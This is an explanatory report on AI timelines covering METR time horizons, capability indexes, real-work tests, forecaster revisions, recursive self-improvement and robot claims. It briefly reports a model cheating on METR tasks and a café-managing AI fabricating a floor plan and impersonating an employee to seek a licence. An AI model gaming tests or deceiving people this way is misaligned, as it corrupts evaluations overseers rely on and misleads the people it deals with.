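Apart from statements by the developers' executives, the main evidence comes from tests that outsiders run on successive models and forecasts by people who don't build them. The most widely cited test result is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

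### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that is less sensitive to one very slow person. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

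The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

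The best models had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, 1.5 hours in March 2025 and 12 hours in March 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

### Extending the trend

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then in *t* months it will be

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months. For more recent models it has been about four months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts it at 3.5. The table starts from 12 hours in March 2026 and works out when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

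| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 129 hours | 13 months | April 2027 |
| 4 months | 96 hours | 15 months | June 2027 |
| 7 months | 39 hours | 27 months | June 2028 |

June 2027 and June 2028 are almost exactly the start and end of the window for powerful AI in Amodei's June 2026 essay. The match supports his dates much less than it appears to, because Amodei was also extending a trend, and completing half of a set of month-long programming tasks is a far lower standard than outperforming Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

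The starting point is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon. With a four-month doubling time, a true horizon of 66 hours would have put month-long tasks within reach by August 2026, while one of 5.3 hours would delay them until November 2027.

The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every horizon twice as long leaves the doubling time unchanged.

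Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that does affect the trend. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, so part of the horizon's rapid growth over the next year came from passing through this easier range. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months in that year and every four months in the year after, so four months is the safer guess for the future.

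Wiblin also once objected to extending the line because he suspected that developers were getting longer horizons by letting models use more and more computing power on each question, which would eventually make AI more expensive than people. He largely dropped this objection after Redwood Research found that the cost of a successful AI run had stayed at about 3% of the cost of a person. He still expects growth to slow around 2030 unless something new turns up, because by then AI will be using so much of the world's chips and memory that developers won't be able to keep diverting supply from phones and games.

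### Why a horizon doesn't give a date for AGI

An AI with a one-month horizon would still fail at half of month-long tasks. More attempts would help only with tasks it sometimes completes, so a company would still need people for the third or so that it never completes. Replacing all staff would require very high reliability, which Wiblin thinks is several more doublings away.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The professionals METR hires have never seen the code before, much like new employees. Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Measured against that person, a 12-hour horizon would be about 70 minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

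By the spring of 2026, few tests were still hard enough to measure the best models. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably. In the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had times from people, and the rest were estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

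Cheating makes the measurements less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to predict when the "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this method has "huge weaknesses". Even with perfect measurements, nobody would know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking,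 and the answer can change the predicted date enormously. The group now prefers to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress at that rate. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

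Differences of two or three points mean little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put GPT-6 Astra at 166 rather than 169. The single number also doesn't show differences between subjects. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The index is most useful for checking whether progress is speeding up. In July, Wiblin thought it probably wasn't. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, Mythos had produced about six months' worth of progress in three months, but the old pace seemed to return over the following two. He suspected the jump was a one-off gain from training a much larger model.

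By November, METR had estimated that scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 1.4 is closer to the truth, progress has sped up, but by much less than the headlines about Anthropic suggested.

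No score on the index marks the arrival of AGI, so a faster rise doesn't show how much further AI has to go.

### Tests of untidy work

Tests that resemble whole jobs better show how far AI still has to go, and their results differ greatly from those on well-defined tasks. GDPval, an example of the well-defined kind, gives clear instructions for office tasks from 44 occupations. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders were AI models.

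Models do much worse when they have to run a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. The leading models' final balance rose tenfold over a year, from about $1,000 to about $10,000, but Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player could make more than $60,000. If the balance kept growing at that rate, models would pass that figure in spring 2027. However, the game is a poor guide to real business because it rewards odd tactics, such as talking suppliers into giving away stock almost free. Some newer models earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically.

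Andon Labs went further and put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a real shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application, impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in its first two months. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses are weaker evidence of the AI's ability than the mistakes are. Wiblin thought the shop's AI managed daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

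In AA-Briefcase, a test released around July, models have to do a month of work in fields such as product management, using thousands of disorganised files. The best performer, Claude Fable 5, completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. This all-or-nothing scoring is harsh, since a person who got most of a month's work right would probably keep their job.

Developers have released stronger models since July, but the weakness was still there in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of employees.

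METR also published an updated time-horizon chart in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

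*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures OpenAI has published on its agents' work inside the company. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% success rate suggests a horizon of two or three hours, compared with METR's 16 or more. Much of that gap could arise because METR bases its task times on people who don't know the code. If someone familiar with the code needs only a tenth of the time, METR's 16 hours becomes 1.6.

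The gap is much wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used Epoch's index to estimate how long a task AI could complete 80% of the time under METR's method. For the best models in September, the estimate was 26.7 hours. The companies' internal data on real work gave about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the estimate was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. In a more careful comparison, Naam matched each company's models with their own index scores, and the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

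Critics of Naam's comparison point out that some tasks in a company's records may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers gave their agents had no solution, even a flawless AI could not score above 80%. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

For timelines, it matters more whether AI is catching up on untidy work. Wiblin thinks no existing test can settle this, because there is no common measure for debugging a program and managing a café. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap between the two was widening. This evidence is useful but covers only four months at one company.

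The answer probably depends on how developers train their models. They let a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed, which works best when a computer can check the result. If this training also improves judgement on work that no computer can check, AI might learn to run the café without much further invention. If it doesn't, AI could be superhuman at programming and mathematics for years while remaining mediocre at running a small business.

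### Why forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

Outside forecasters have changed their minds twice since early 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

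Many forecasters then became more cautious. Greenblatt had thought that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that the horizon's doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to around 135. Progress had sped up, but without the very large jumps he had considered possible. Around the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was late 2029.

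AI itself had not slowed down. GPT-5 was on the existing trend, as Wiblin points out, but people had hoped for more.

The mood changed in December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5 had made agents useful to programmers. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

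In July, Wiblin brought his own forecast forward by about a year because of useful agents, the AI companies' revenue and Anthropic's reports of faster research. He also noticed that the rent for a 2022 AI chip had risen 50% since December, although computing power normally gets about 30% cheaper each year. Customers apparently wanted more AI than the available chips could supply. The time-horizon chart didn't affect his view, because the horizon had kept doubling every four months, as he expected.

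The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. The acceleration implied by METR's estimate had less than a 4% probability in their earlier models.

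They reached the new dates by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 once they kept only the scenarios that matched METR's estimate. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of it, so one error could shift most of the dates. They also couldn't say with confidence why their August model had been so wrong, which is a reason to doubt that the new one is accurate to within a few months.

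*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The arrival of superintelligent AI "as soon as next year", mentioned in the article's headline, is an early possibility rather than Sentinel's central date.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, had been one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason why he changed his mind. Critics of short timelines could reply that they would have expected AI to excel first in mathematics, because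 proofs can be checked.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast later that month, has seen the same results, but his median date for full automation is 2040. He also takes the early dates seriously, giving about a 20% chance that AI improving itself will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

### How the outside forecasts compare with the developers'

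| Forecaster | Milestone | Date in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Sentinel, via Croxton | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

Forecasts from Sentinel and Patel now fall within the developers' range of 2027 to 2030, and the AI Futures Project's forecast is at the early end of it, so outsiders no longer necessarily expect AI later than the companies do. Erdil's median date for full automation is about a decade after most of the developers' dates, partly because full automation covers far more than AI research does.

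Surveys of AI researchers give even later dates, but they go out of date quickly. In 2023, before any of the AI agents described above existed, the median survey forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

Recent AI progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

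If Todd's rule also held for longer forecasts, Amodei's "year or two" for powerful AI would become one to six years, or mid-2027 to mid-2032. That range includes the dates from the AI Futures Project, Sentinel and Patel, but not Erdil's median. But the rule is based on forecasts of a few months. Many of those were about the well-defined tasks on which AI has improved fastest, and powerful AI would also have to do less well-defined ones.

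## Testing the claim that AI will speed up its own development

The shortest timelines assume that AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI. If each model helps developers build a better one sooner, capabilities could arrive well ahead of forecasts based on past trends. Progress could be fast without continuing to accelerate if people still have to do the slowest parts of the work.

The usual name for this process, recursive self-improvement, has more than one meaning. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. A company can truthfully report self-improvement in the first sense while being far from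 it in the second.

Experts also disagree about where the use of AI in research is leading. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, found that some observers see this use as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### The steps of the loop

Suppose a team at an AI company wants a model that makes fewer mistakes in long calculations. Its work would go roughly like this:

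1. **Choose a question.** Someone decides that long calculations deserve staff and chips more than a dozen rival ideas do.
2. **Design.** The team proposes a change, such as a new kind of practice problem, and a test that would show whether it helped.
3. **Build.** They write the code and assemble the data.
4. **Run.** They train small models with and without the change, and repair whatever crashes.
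5. **Analyse.** They judge whether the improvement is real and whether it would survive in a far larger model.
6. **Train a successor.** They combine the changes that worked and train the next model with them.

AI speeds up its own development if a model helps build a successor that is better at this work than it is, so that the next round goes faster. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can delay all the others.

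AI has advanced furthest in the middle of the loop. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would speed up far less. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen because agents now do much of the troubleshooting, and one team has ended its office hours.

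There has been some progress on the last step too. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training turns a model that has learned to predict text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Luna has the same version number as Sol, so this is not a clear case of a model building a better one, and people still supervise many parts of the process.

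Choosing the question has changed least. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write.

### What Anthropic has measured

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Anthropic's staff survey is more directly relevant. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The survey also made its comparison with having no AI, so it doesn't show how much faster the work was going than a year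 earlier, when staff already had AI help.

Some of the extra output contributes little to developing the next model. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But the company would probably have left the errors alone without Claude, so the fixes did not save it four years of research.

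Anthropic has also tested judgement, which matters more for whether AI can develop itself without people. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed each model only the work up to that moment, and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

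The researcher had chosen badly at these moments and so was easy to beat. To check whether the judge just preferred Claude's answers, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude would make the better choice about 42% of the time. It would do so more than half the time only if researchers chose badly at more than two-thirds of all such moments, which seems unlikely at a leading AI company.

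Claude could still be useful as an adviser, because a researcher can take its good suggestions and ignore the rest. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is also fast, though Anthropic did not report a trend for the moments when researchers chose well.

The most complete demonstration came from a safety project in which Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for a strong model that does only as well as its weak supervisor, to 100%, for one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, with computing costs of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Working out which small-scale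 results will transfer is a large part of the analysis step.

### What OpenAI has measured

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As recently as May, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its staff worked. eWeek points out that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, added up across agents running simultaneously. An agent that spends five hours on a dead end adds five hours to the total, so the figure measures how much researchers use agents rather than how much research the agents complete.

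The spending figures give a better idea of how valuable researchers find AI. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. But researchers do not pay these bills themselves, and OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It had much more computing power by then, so agents can't be the only cause of the increase.

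OpenAI reports that agents needed human help on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. This figure makes the agents look more capable than they are because it excludes the tasks they failed even with help.

### Google DeepMind's conflicting reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the process, with humans still involved.

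The company's code figures look similar to Anthropic's. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If AI's share of coding can double in five months without a significant change in the overall pace, Anthropic's code figures are a poor guide to how fast its models are improving.

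On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

The report and the interview may both be accurate. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug new models, which is self-improvement only in the loose sense. Releasing four versions of one generation in five weeks is also different from improving the best version faster. If the problems are getting harder, AI's help could be a major factor in progress while the pace stays the same. The work may also have sped up after September. The 217-page safety report deserves more weight than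 remarks about a run of product launches.

### Amdahl's law

Anthropic gives its code-review bottleneck as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project lasts 100 days and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster, that part takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20. The project then takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

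| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

People's work takes up 71% of the 28-day project. Making AI's part another ten times faster would save about 7 days, while handing AI half of what people still do, at the original tenfold speed, would save 9. As AI speeds up the coding, the remaining gains depend more on judgement, and Claude's suggestions there were worse than good human choices.

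The law also explains how code output can rise eightfold while the overall pace rises much less. Making just 57% of the work eight times faster would be enough to double the overall pace, which is METR's November estimate for Anthropic.

Anthropic argues that the part left to people is small because AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. It says ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The company estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, the maximum speedup would be 20 times. Wiblin is more doubtful, because coding is a shrinking part of the work of staff at these companies, and AI could take many more years to learn some of the long, messy tasks that remain. Anthropic and Wiblin disagree mainly about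 the value of *p*, which the figures on code and running time don't measure.

The formula can also be wrong in either direction, because it assumes that the work itself stays the same. A team that can code with very little effort might try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try, and so need less judgement. But AI can also create work, as it did for Anthropic's code reviewers, though it may be able to help with that work too. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

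### The limit set by computing power

An agent might write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day. If the experiment takes six days to run, the total falls only from seven days to a little over six. A team could run several experiments at once, but only if it had enough chips, and the agents need chips as well.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the computing power a company uses for experiments, running its research agents and training the final model. A shortage of computing power for any of these uses, or of high-quality data, could hold back the feedback loop, however clever the agents became.

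OpenAI's researchers were apparently already short of chips. In the week after the company tightened security around Astra in August, it assigned 59% fewer chips to models of that class. About 85% of the freed chips went to work on other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run.

The world's supply of AI computing power has been tripling every year, according to Wiblin, but the number of machines that print the chips is growing by only 20% a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra money could buy more chips and data. That loop will be slower than one that runs through software, because somebody has to build the factories and power stations. Anthropic expects that if AI took over all AI research, the pace of progress would depend almost entirely on computing power and on how quickly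 the systems learned to use it more efficiently.

### When better AI is only enough to keep up

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken more and more research effort, and the same may be true of AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be to overcome this. They measure the quality of AI methods by algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. Training a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, now takes about 1/700 of the computing power it took that year. They then ask under what conditions progress would keep speeding up even if the company added no more staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

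Let *Ȧ* be the amount by which efficiency improves in a given period, and *C* the capability of the AI. Progress accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term is the direct effect of past improvements on new ones, which is well below 1 if ideas are getting harder to find. The product is the loop through AI, in which more efficient methods produce more capable AI, which then finds more improvements. The total has to exceed 1 for efficiency's growth rate to rise, because *Ȧ* has to more than double when *A* doubles.

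Suppose the first term is 0.4. The loop through AI then has to supply more than 0.6. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.3% more capable, each 1% gain in capability has to produce more than 2% more improvements. If any step in the loop has a weaker effect, the other steps need stronger effects to compensate.

In this model, AI could do all the research and progress could still slow down, if improvements became harder to find more quickly than AI became better at finding them. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain in this model, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one about.

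With the data available in September 2026, the model's condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. The index usually rises about 14 points a year, so a year's progress would have to make research about seven times as productive to meet the condition, but at 9% per point it makes research only 3.3 times as productive. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it is too high if staff overrate the help. But the gain per point has also been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

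Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, uses their model and reaches a more sceptical answer. He calculates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas a rise from 9% to 15% is less than a doubling. Neither number is strong evidence, because two uses of the same model produced such different results. Naam expects AI to keep improving extremely quickly without exploding, but admits that he may be underestimating it, as many forecasters have.

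Both calculations predate METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate is evidence that the loop is getting stronger, but it doesn't meet the model's condition, which assumes no growth in computing power.

Even if such a loop did sustain itself, the resulting AI might have uneven abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI methods from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could quickly get better at making training more efficient but still manage a café poorly. Predictions about AI research would then come true much earlier than predictions about AGI.

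### What OpenAI's March 2028 target would need

OpenAI's research intern does well-defined tasks of up to a few days. An automated researcher has to take on larger projects, notice when an approach is failing and choose another.

That would require agents to work far more independently. Suppose they could get through half of all working days without help, and success on one day didn't affect the odds on another. They would finish a 20-day project unaided about once in a million attempts. To finish half of such projects unaided, they would have to get through about 97% of days without help. OpenAI's target allows supervision, so the system wouldn't need to be that reliable, but people would have to step in far less often than they do now, or supervision would become the new bottleneck.

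OpenAI would also need enough chips to run such agents alongside their experiments, and a way to keep the agents under control. The company writes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". It says it will slow or stop work that it can't make safe, so it could miss the date by choice.

In June, Altman and Pachocki gave a weaker version of the target, in which AI may be doing "a significant fraction" of the research alongside staff. This version is much easier to meet, and someone who counts running time could argue that it has already been met. A fairer test of the original target would be to pick month-long projects at random from those OpenAI's researchers are about to start, and see whether the system can complete them with no more guidance than a newly hired researcher would get.

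Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast is harder to satisfy. He gives a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That is about twice the probability Greenblatt gave in the spring for full automation of AI research by the same date.

### Measurements that would show the loop closing

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and safely publish. The most useful would be how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, how the company divides research spending between people, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Small changes would also make several existing measurements more informative.

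| Measurement | Latest result | Sign that the loop is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Human help on successful tasks at OpenAI | Needed in over half of 4 to 8 hour tasks | Rarely needed, even on month-long projects |
| Planning by agents at OpenAI | A minimal share of their output | Agents propose most projects and people approve them |
| Claude's next steps at Anthropic | Better in 64% of weak moments, about 20% of strong ones | Better in most moments picked at random |
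| Gain in research productivity per index point, from Cunningham and colleagues | About 9% | 15% or more |
| Overall pace at Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up | Faster progress without faster growth in chips or staff |

Faster progress from the same chips and staff would be the most convincing sign, but also one of the last to appear. As METR (2026) points out, a capability index can show an acceleration only after a model with the new abilities exists. Lists of discoveries by AI are available sooner, but companies are more likely to report successes than failures. Intervention rates and tests of judgement avoid both problems if a company publishes them regularly, including in months when the results get worse.

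## Judging the timelines for robots

AI that can design better AI still can't do physical work such as stocking shelves, so timelines for robots need separate evidence. In its June 2026 report on self-improving AI, Anthropic wrote that robotics "might quickly follow", getting better and cheaper along a similar path. It gave no date, and the word "might" makes the claim very hard to refute. It also cautioned that self-improving AI would not by itself immediately change industrial production.

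### The dated claims

In June 2025 Altman wrote that robots able to handle real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. Robots have welded cars for decades, so he presumably meant a general-purpose robot that can learn many jobs and work in places built for people. A fair test would be whether, by the end of 2027, customers are paying for a robot that does several different jobs without a person controlling it.

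He also imagined people building the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to make more robots. He gave no date for this, saying only that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off".

Musk gives numbers as well as dates. His car company, Tesla, is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. In July 2024 he posted on X that Tesla would have useful robots working in its own factories in 2025 and, "hopefully", high production for other companies in 2026. In March 2025 he told staff that Tesla hoped to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year.

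Tesla did not announce its first production-quality humanoids until October 2026, so any it built in 2025 were prototypes. The production-quality robots came off a line in Fremont, California, where Tesla used to make two of its car models. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Musk told investors Tesla would start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027, and that they should not expect large sales that year. If that date holds, other companies will have waited 41 months from the 2024 post rather than 29. Tesla's operating profit had just fallen 56% from a year earlier, which gave Musk a reason to promote its robots, so his caution is more believable than his earlier optimism.

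In early December, Musk said that large-scale production of Optimus could come around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). He didn't say how many robots that meant (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026), and Tesla's own report still has a dash in place of a figure for Optimus production capacity.

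Tesla's production targets for its Optimus robots are hard to interpret. Schurman (2026), in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up*, describes a goal of 1,000 a week, while Tiarsmith (2026), in *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week*, describes a goal of 20,000. The higher figure roughly matches the Fremont line's design capacity of a million a year. In October Musk said that rate was at least another year away. Tesla has not published how many robots it makes, how many orders it has or how much it earns from them.

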